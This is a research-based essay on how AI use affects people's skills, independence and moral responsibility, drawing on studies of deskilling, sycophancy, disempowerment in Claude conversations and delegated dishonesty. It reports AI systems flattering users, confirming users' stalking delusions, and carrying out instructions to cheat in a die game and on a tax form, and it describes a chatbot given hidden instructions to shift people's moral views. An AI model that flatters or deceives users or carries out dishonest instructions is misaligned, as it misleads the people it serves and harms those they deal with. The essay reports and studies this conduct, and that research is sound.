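The Norwegian study had no comparison group, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Trainees normally improve over two years, so an unchanged result could hide some harm. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they were unlikely to come to depend on it. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline after doctors began using AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal", though those doctors too may have improved simply with time. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among doctors in only one study,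 the Polish one, which was observational. Later research suggests that AI does not make experts lose their skills.

### When a lost skill doesn't matter

Many people would say that losing a skill doesn't matter if the tool that replaces it is dependable. Few sailors today can find their position from the stars, because satellite navigation works better. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. But a navy can guard against that risk by training some of its officers, and weekend sailors hardly need the skill.

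*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, strengthens this answer. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, and so is part of his mind. Someone who always has an AI model to hand could make a similar claim. On this view, testing her without the AI is as unfair as testing Otto without his notebook, and experiments that do so measure only part of her ability.

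Otto has better reason to trust his notebook than a chatbot's user has to trust its answers. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind partly because he always has it with him and automatically believes what is in it. His trust is reasonable because he wrote the entries himself and accepted them at the time. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, is new to the person who asked for it. If she believes it as automatically as Otto believes his notebook, she is doing what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. So the habit that would make the chatbot part of her mind also stops her from noticing its mistakes. Clark seems to recognise this danger. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he still defends the idea that people think with their tools, but argues that they will have to get better at judging which tools to trust and when.

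Sailors are also better placed to check their tool than many users of AI. A sailor who can't navigate by the stars can still see that her satellite receiver is wrong if it puts her ship two miles inland, because checking it takes different and much easier skills. Some uses of AI are similar. Anyone can judge a soup made from an AI's recipe by tasting it. But a program can run without errors and still contain a security flaw that only someone who understands the code would find. Finding the flaw takes much of the same knowledge as writing the code, so programmers who let their coding skills lapse can't safely count on still being able to check the AI's work.

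Somebody also has to judge whether a system is dependable. Engineers can test a satellite navigation system on behalf of every sailor, and it will work in much the same way for years. AI models change every few months, and one that is excellent at contract law may be poor at tax. Specialists could test them for everyone else, and a second AI system can do part of the work, as the classifier in Claude Code does. Most people could then do without most skills, as they already do with plumbing. Each field would still need to train enough people who know it well enough to test the systems.

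### Where the next experts come from

A senior lawyer can spot a bad clause in an AI's draft because she spent years drafting contracts herself. Her trainees may never get that practice, because the AI drafts for them. Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983, when automated plants depended on operators who had learned the work by running the plants by hand. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper on medical education, Ke and colleagues call this problem "never-skilling".

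Novices have the most to learn, but they also have strong reasons to let AI do the work. Shen and Tamkin note that in most studies, less experienced workers get the largest boost from it. Their managers may not notice the problem, because the work looks good. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people did worse once the AI was gone than their results with it had suggested.

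Firms may also decide not to hire novices. Fan cites early evidence that companies adopting AI have taken on fewer junior staff. This can make sense for a single company, since training costs money and a trained employee can leave for a competitor. But if every company waits for others to train people, the profession runs short of experts.

Using AI in training does not have to prevent people from becoming experts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that newly trained doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better in their later independent work than those who had learned without it. The study included only six doctors, but the result makes sense because a system that marks polyps on the screen can teach a beginner what they look like. A doctor using such a system still has to examine the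 image, whereas an AI that drafts a contract leaves the trainee with much less to do.

Tests without AI can at least reveal who has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice patterns suggested heavy reliance on AI improved more slowly, unless they had reached elite contests. Qualifying for these contests takes skill, so the AI users who get in are probably those who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. These findings are only correlations, and an entrance test doesn't help the people who fail it.

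A profession that stopped training novices would not notice the damage for a long time. Suppose it takes ten years to train an expert, who then works for another 25. If the profession takes on no more novices, the number of experts stays the same for ten years, because people already in training replace those who retire. After that, it falls each year by 4% of the original number. If the profession starts training again as soon as it notices the shortage, the first new experts arrive ten years later, when the number of experts has fallen by about 40%. AI may have improved so much by then that the profession needs fewer experts, but the remaining experts would have to judge whether that was true.

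## How do attachment and flattery affect people's independence?

Someone can know enough to catch an AI's mistake and still not want to look for one. Suppose a woman has complained to a chatbot about her brother every evening for a year, and it has nearly always agreed with her. She has lost no skill, but she has grown fond of the chatbot. When it drafts a furious letter to her brother, she may read it less critically than she would a stranger's draft.

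### Why a program can seem like a friend

People readily treat machines as if they were people, a habit called anthropomorphism. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and rearranged the sentence by a fixed rule. A user who typed that she was unhappy might get back a question about whether coming here would help her not to be unhappy. If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on". Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. That doesn't prove she took it for a person, since people also want privacy when they write a diary. But Weizenbaum was alarmed that people confided so quickly in a program that understood nothing, and he later argued that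 computers should not do work that calls for human understanding.

Later experiments found that people follow social rules with computers even while denying it. In 1999 Clifford Nass and colleagues had students learn from a computer and then rate it. The students rated it more kindly when they answered on that computer than on a different one, as if they wanted to spare its feelings. In an experiment by B. J. Fogg and Nass, people did more work for a computer that had helped them than for another computer.

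Chatbots can also set off reactions that psychologists first studied between people. In 1961 Donn Byrne showed students a questionnaire that a stranger had supposedly filled in, and they liked the stranger much more when the answers matched their own. People also become attached partly to whoever is around. In 1950 Leon Festinger and colleagues reported that residents of MIT student housing chose next-door neighbours as friends about four times as often as people four doors away.

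These reactions work fairly well between people. Someone who is kind to you, shares your opinions and always answers the phone probably does care about you, because doing all that takes time and effort. A chatbot can be just as attentive to millions of people at once, so its attention is much weaker evidence that it cares.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 AI models, including GPT-4o. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Across the whole study,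 models endorsed what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did.

The researchers then tested how this support affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model set up to support or criticise their behaviour. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

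| Experiment | Feeling "in the right", supportive vs critical AI | Willingness to repair, supportive vs critical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Among participants who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

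The live chat was the most realistic test and had the smallest effects. The experiments also had no neutral-advice group, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them surer of themselves. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who became more convinced that they were right may have been right. But even participants who reached the correct opinion lost some independence, because their opinions of their own conduct depended partly on a setting that the researchers chose at random.

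Participants rated the supportive AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more inclined to ask it again.

Knowing that flattery comes from a machine doesn't seem to protect people from it much. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but the supportive reply swayed both groups about equally. Fogg and Nass found something similar in 1997, in an experiment with 41 people. Participants who were told that the computer's praise had nothing to do with their performance still felt better about their work and about the computer than people who got plain feedback, and about as good as those who believed the praise was sincere.

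Neither experiment gave people months to learn. Pay and feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants better at rejecting wrong answers, but a family quarrel has no correct answer to check against. If a woman refuses to apologise and her sister stops phoning, she can conclude that her sister is unreasonable, and the chatbot may well agree. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants also described the supportive model as "objective" or "fair", which makes its flattery hard to discount, and the more objective people thought their adviser was, the more it swayed them.

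### What 1.5 million conversations contained

In these experiments, researchers decided how the AI would behave. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort her view of reality by convincing her that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might distort her value judgement by pressuring her to put economic needs ahead of nature when that isn't what she values. Her action would be distorted if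 she were short of time and submitted an AI-drafted public comment that misstates her position.

A transcript rarely shows what a user values or what she did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who could disempower a patient by controlling her prescriptions and much of what she understands about her health, though a good doctor doesn't. They counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user returning to say that she had sent Claude's message and regretted it.

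The rates below come from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

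In severe cases of reality distortion, Claude responded "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. In such conversations, Claude endorsed users' existing beliefs much more often than it made things up, which was rare. Users then built on those endorsements. When the risk was to users' actions, Claude usually wrote a complete script for them. Some users had it compose their romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. A few later told Claude that the message "wasn't me".

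About one in ten conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs showed signs of having done so. For actions, it was about one in fifty. Sharma and colleagues consider their counts of actual harm a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. Most users who had adopted a false belief showed no regret and went on believing it.

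The risk was highest in conversations about personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. The overall figures are low partly because so many people use Claude to write code.

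The figures are also per conversation, not per person. Severe cases of reality distortion are almost certainly concentrated among some users, since Anthropic reports that these patterns most often involve people who repeatedly ask for guidance on emotionally charged decisions. If the cases were spread at random, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have a better than even chance of at least one. The problem therefore probably affects fewer people than a random spread would, but affects them much more. Potential for distortion was also more common where users showed signs of a crisis or of strong attachment to Claude. Severe signs of vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300, and severe attachment in about one in 1,200, most often with Claude in the role of therapist or romantic partner.

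Another Claude model rated the conversations, and the evidence for its accuracy is weaker than it looks. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except those the human rated severe. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but rating errors could not easily explain such a large difference between relationships and software.

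Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, so new models can't be the whole explanation. Nor can the growing share of personal topics, because the rate also rose within those topics. Perhaps users had become more willing to confide in Claude. Or perhaps better models failed less often at ordinary tasks, so users had less to complain about and personal conversations made up a larger share of those they rated. The researchers could not separate these causes.

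Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to undermine their independence than to conversations in general. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. But it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

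### How approval becomes training

These ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train their models. In a common method, people compare two replies and choose the better one. The developer trains a preference model to predict those choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score highly with that model. This can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody wants one. If people choose a reply that agrees with them slightly more often than an equally good one that doesn't, the preference model learns to score agreement slightly higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards agreeing. People usually choose within minutes, long before a user could find out whether she should have apologised to her sister.

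In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users had found absurdly flattering. The company said that adding a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users like it and come back for more. The GPT-4o case shows that users object to obvious flattery, but they may not notice the milder kind.

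Sharma and colleagues tested whether one preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, also favoured replies that undermine the user's independence. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each and had the preference model pick the best. The replies it picked undermined independence about as often as the replies did on average. This is less worrying than the theory, because the preference model did not reward such behaviour, but it did not discourage it either.

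Developers no longer train on human preferences alone, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. But less sycophancy would solve only part of the problem, because users often asked for a verdict or a script and accepted it with little argument.

### Chatbots and loneliness

Friends can protect a person's independence by telling her when she is wrong. A chatbot that never flatters her might still weaken that protection if it replaces time with friends. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

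Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by taking AI away. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, assigned at random, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. That group also saw more people in person, but their working time and general mood did not change significantly.

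Emotional attachment probably doesn't explain this result, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only about 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants wrote that they had asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. Practical questions, such as how to fix a spreadsheet, also give people a reason to talk to each other.

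Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, and people who took the longer break also reported feeling more competent and autonomous. These later results are less reliable because only 442 people answered the final survey, about 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have influenced their answers.

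Chatbots designed for companionship don't necessarily relieve loneliness either. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia with nearly 300 students in their first term. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted daily with a very supportive AI companion, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The AI companion did no better than the journal, and apparently no worse.

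In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must also have had a close human friend. People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

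The survey can't show that AI companions cause loneliness, because researchers questioned each person only once and didn't assign the companions at random. Lonely people may turn to AI for company, or something else may cause both loneliness and AI use. For example, a boy whose family moves to a new town may become lonely and start talking to a chatbot, but he would have been lonely without it. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that young people's wellbeing was more closely linked to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits, and any of these could affect who seeks out an AI companion. Gallup's researchers warned that their findings could not settle which explanation was right.

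### When AI support helps

AI use can also correlate with better social lives. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes a study of teenagers in which the largest group used AI often, but as a tool and within limits, and had the strongest social lives. The teenagers who didn't use AI were the most isolated, but they were also the poorest, so the study doesn't show that AI makes people sociable, just as Gallup's survey doesn't show that it makes them lonely.

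Experiments give firmer evidence of some benefits. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person. This is consistent with Li's less encouraging result if the relief is real but doesn't last. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for psychotherapy, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half among depressed users, much more than among people on a waiting list. Therapists helped develop Therabot and staff monitored the conversations, so the result may not apply to a general chatbot whose training rewards immediate approval. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI that found no lasting benefits for wellbeing.

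A person can also rely on a chatbot's support without losing her independence. A widower who talks to one at three in the morning, when he doesn't want to wake his daughter, may be calmer the next day and better able to make his own decisions. Sharma and colleagues think immediate safety should come before independence in an acute crisis, because a chatbot that insisted on helping someone clarify her values could delay the help she needs.

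## Do people stay morally responsible when AI advises or acts for them?

People bring many moral questions to chatbots, such as whether to apologise to a sister or report a colleague. Someone who follows bad advice on such a question is still to blame, because "the chatbot told me to" is a poor excuse. But moral maturity also involves taking responsibility, which means treating the decision as one's own and being ready to answer for it. A person can lose that readiness and still be just as blameworthy.

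### Advice that people don't notice following

On 14 December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied the wording and started a new conversation each time, and some answers favoured the sacrifice while others opposed it. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they then showed 1,851 Americans one of these answers and one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, someone can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people normally approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

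The advice changed judgements in both versions. In the bridge version it even reversed the majority view. Most people approved of the push after reading an argument for the sacrifice, and most disapproved after reading one against it. It made almost no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Many of them may have been right, since advice can reverse a majority without changing most people's minds. But the judgements participants thought they would have made on their own still varied with the advice they had read, which wouldn't have happened if they had known how far it had moved them. Sharma and colleagues saw no signs in Claude's conversations that users had adopted values that weren't theirs, but this is less reassuring because users who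 don't notice a change are unlikely to mention it.

Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this in advance, but people who skim advice are probably less affected by it, so the effect on a less attentive public may be smaller.

Newer models give steadier answers. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten scenarios came in two wordings, and each model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of them. But the models disagreed with one another on 21 of the 100 scenarios, so the answer a person gets to a contested question may now depend on which company's app she uses.

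The model's verdict may also depend on how she tells the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four slightly older models judge who was at fault in 2,939 quarrels from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as the models' ordinary inconsistency would produce. Retelling the quarrel from another point of view altered 24.3%, and someone describing her own quarrel can usually offer only one point of view.

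Even a consistent adviser can mislead people if someone has instructed it to sway them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral it was to do things such as promote a poorly performing relative as a manager. A chatbot with hidden instructions then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that avoided moral topics, so they probably didn't realise it was trying to persuade them.

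The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, though, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same thing twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Choosing at random which way the chatbot pushed would have been more convincing, because ratings of the comparison scenarios started near the middle, at 5.4, and had little room to drift towards it.

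### Do the adviser's reasons matter?

People can be influenced by advice and still act responsibly, as long as they respond to the reasons for it and not just to the recommendation. A friend, for example, may point out something you had missed and give you a good reason to change your mind.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, investigated this with everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. In the last of three experiments, 663 people in Britain gave their opinion, chatted with an AI adviser and then read its recommendation to take the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons for the recommendation, another read only a restatement of the problem, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated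 at $200.

Sensible reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did. In these two groups, opinions moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale towards the selfish option. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if nothing looks wrong, go along with it. In an earlier experiment, they had the adviser first give useless answers to other questions, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance for a team whose members weren't doing their share. People rated this adviser far lower, but its later advice on the laptop or a similar dilemma swayed them just as much.

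Krügel and colleagues found the same in a follow-up with 1,269 people, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). Giving reasons for the advice made no difference, even when people believed the adviser was human. The researchers suggest that advice of any kind offers an easy way out of a dilemma, and that chatbots make it easier to find.

The laptop result, at least, may have a more charitable explanation. The reason for taking $300 instead of $200 is obvious, so a recommendation without reasons may have prompted people to think of it themselves. Reasons may matter more when the advice is surprising. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) divided 165 people into four groups. One group judged moral dilemmas unaided, while the other three first heard answers that mostly went against prevailing opinion. An apparent AI, really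 a set of recordings, swayed people more when it gave a sentence or two of justification than when it gave none. With justification, it swayed them nearly as much as six people on a video call who all gave the same answer.

People do care about reasons when they choose an adviser. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered 121 people three AI advisers. The most popular, with 40% of choices, argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. So people may want an adviser that makes them think, but then think little about its advice.

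### Cheating by turning a dial

A person who gets advice from an AI still has to act on it herself. If an AI agent acts for her, she may never have to do anything that feels wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a simple test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. The rolls added up to 35 and the highest possible total was 60, so someone who reported all sixes earned 25 cents more than someone who reported honestly.

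Some of the 597 participants in the first experiment reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a machine report them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
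| A machine learning from examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same percentages among those who did.

The figure for the dial needs some caution, because Köbis and colleagues counted anyone who chose a setting short of full accuracy as at least partly dishonest, and participants might have taken a dial with "profit" at one end as an invitation to use it. The result held when they changed the labels. The fall from 95% to 75% is in some ways more surprising, and the researchers had not expected it. Those participants had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a 6 whenever the die showed a 1, yet more of them lied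 than when people reported the rolls themselves. Perhaps writing one false rule feels less bad than entering several false numbers.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, about as often from the human as from the machine. In a later test with a tax form, where the tax went to the Red Cross, people intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%. People were not much more willing to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person, and they cheated most when they could get the dishonest result without asking for it.

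The difference between human and AI agents was much larger than the difference in the requests they received. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. Four AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed about 95% of these instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax test. On those figures, replacing human agents with these models would produce at least one and a half times as many full-scale lies, even if nobody made more dishonest requests. These models are now old, and their successors may refuse more often. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to stop most of the tested models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked best, but an employer can't write a separate ban for every lie an employee might think of.

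### How delegation creates moral distance

Moral distance is a separation between a person and the harm she causes that makes the harm feel less like her own doing. Delegating to a machine can create it in several ways. Someone who sets a goal needn't choose the method, so she can avoid picturing the lie the machine might tell. She may not be sure it will lie, so she can tell herself and others that she only wanted a good result. And she doesn't have to ask a subordinate face to face to do something unethical, or hear him refuse. Köbis and colleagues think this distance lowers the "moral cost" of cheating, their term for the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as dishonest.

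Long before AI existed, managers set impossible sales targets and didn't ask how their staff met them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people who had to share money through an agent tended to choose the agents who gave the least away. But in the paper's own experiment, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative when they faced a loss that the group could avert only if enough members contributed. An instruction given in advance may hold someone to a generous plan that she would abandon under pressure, much as a standing order keeps up her donations to charity. Whether delegation makes people behave better or worse depends a good deal on what they have to specify.

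Feeling distant from a harm doesn't make anyone less responsible for it. A landlord who tells pricing software to get the highest rents possible can foresee that it may do something illegal, and if he kept the instruction vague to avoid finding out, his conduct is worse. He might have felt uncomfortable asking a human letting agent to do the same thing, and the agent might have warned him or refused. If the software simply complies, he loses both of those checks.

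Many people seem to recognise the problem. In Köbis and colleagues' study, 74% of the people who had both done a task themselves and delegated it by writing instructions said they would rather do it themselves in future. In Park and colleagues' study, people declined to use any of the AI advisers 12% of the time when the AI would only give advice, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. These tasks were low-stakes or imaginary, though, and people may be less reluctant when an agent saves them several hours.

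### Can moral skill fade?

Even an AI agent that never cheated might weaken its owner's moral abilities by taking away her chances to practise them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this "moral deskilling" in a 2015 paper. Following Aristotle, she argued that people acquire practical moral wisdom by repeatedly noticing what a situation requires, acting on that and seeing what happens. If machines take over the situations that call for such judgement, people's skill may decline or never develop. One of her examples was the care of the old and the sick, where a robot that did the lifting and listening might also leave families fewer chances to learn patience. She did not think this was inevitable, and allowed that technology might instead help people build moral skill.

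In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor argues that AI lacks the moral intelligence of the most ordinary human, but proposes giving it our most meaningless tasks and asks, "What if you never had to file another tax form?" Köbis and colleagues' tax test suggests that tedious work is hard to separate from moral decisions. Filling in a tax form is tedious, but it is one of the few times each year when an ordinary person has to decide whether to be honest with the state.

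The evidence for moral deskilling is thin. The experiments on advice show that AI can change people's moral views, but they don't show that it makes people worse at moral reasoning. Showing that would take before-and-after tests, as it would for any other skill. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets with robot advisers, says that long-term research is still needed to find out whether people absorb an adviser's moral outlook. The tests would also be hard to design. A colleague can confirm that a doctor missed a polyp, but there is no agreed way to check whether someone should forgive a brother. Researchers could at least test whether people notice that a character in a story has come to harm, or whether they can explain their moral judgement to someone who disagrees.

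Until someone does this, the best guide is evidence from other skills. Experienced doctors seem to have kept theirs, while students who let AI do their exercises learned less. If moral skill is similar, asking a chatbot to draft an apology poses little risk to a woman of fifty who has made and repaired many friendships, but may pose more to a boy of fourteen who has never apologised without one.

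### Is deferring to an AI worse in ethics than in medicine?

Losing a skill matters less if a dependable tool replaces it, and some philosophers would say the same of moral judgement. Deferring to an adviser means believing something because the adviser says so, without seeing for oneself why it is true. A patient who takes an antibiotic without understanding how it works defers in this way, and is sensible to do so. According to Landes and colleagues, writers such as Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, who stress reliable decisions and good consequences, favour deferring to an adviser with better moral judgement. If an adviser is right more often than the person it advises, someone who ignores it will do wrong more often, and other people will suffer the consequences. Wanting to develop one's own character would be a rather self-absorbed reason to let that happen.

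The opposing view starts from the observation that relying on someone else's moral judgement seems odd in a way that relying on a doctor's medical judgement doesn't. Landes and colleagues give the example of believing that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. The philosopher Alison Hills explains the oddness by distinguishing knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. A person who understands can explain her decision and work out what to do in a slightly different case. She also does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, which Hills thinks is part of acting well. Someone who returns a lost wallet only because an app told her to does the right thing, but the owner's loss isn't her reason for doing it.

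Both sides can agree that the adviser has to be dependable, but this is harder to establish in ethics than in medicine, where drug trials can count how many patients recover. Researchers studying moral advice have mostly counted how many people like it. People rate models' advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than an expert ethicist's, but in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, a researcher named Maier told PsyPost that these ratings don't make the advice sounder. The models gave opposite verdicts on each of Madur's 21 disputed scenarios, so if those questions have right answers, at least one model got each of them wrong. A person who wants to defer to a model must first choose one, and she can't do that well without some moral judgement of her own.

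In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that users should add a highly reliable AI's output to everything else they know, rather than let it replace their own reasons. He rejects replacement partly because such systems are opaque and don't show when they are failing. Lange is discussing knowledge in general, but his approach seems right for moral advice too. However, Landes and colleagues' results suggest that people find it difficult to follow.

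### A mother's care

Suppose a brother and sister have to decide whether their 84-year-old mother can keep living alone. She has fallen twice at night and wants to stay in her own house. They give an AI system her hospital letters, their finances and an account of the past year, and it recommends a care home.

On the first view, they should probably follow the recommendation if the system has a good record, because their mother needs a good decision more than she needs her children to reach it unaided. The system draws on more information than they have about how often people in her condition fall again. It also isn't affected by tiredness or self-interest, whereas the daughter has been driving over every evening and the son stands to inherit a house that they might have to sell to pay the fees.

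On the second view, they need to know why a home would be better. If the main reason is the danger of falling at night, a night carer might let their mother stay where she is. If the reason is that the daughter is close to collapse, the son could do more of the driving. A family that knows only the program's recommendation can't see these alternatives, and won't know whether to reconsider if their mother gets stronger. She will also ask why they are moving her, and she deserves to hear the reasons, not just that a program recommended it.

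Two further arguments concern who takes responsibility for the decision. Sparrow and Flenady argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that a machine's statements can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them. A doctor who recommends a care home accepts responsibility for that advice, and the family can go back to her if it turns out badly. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that where someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for that person's dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision, even if the AI's decision is correct. Moving a woman out of her home against her wishes comes close to such a case.

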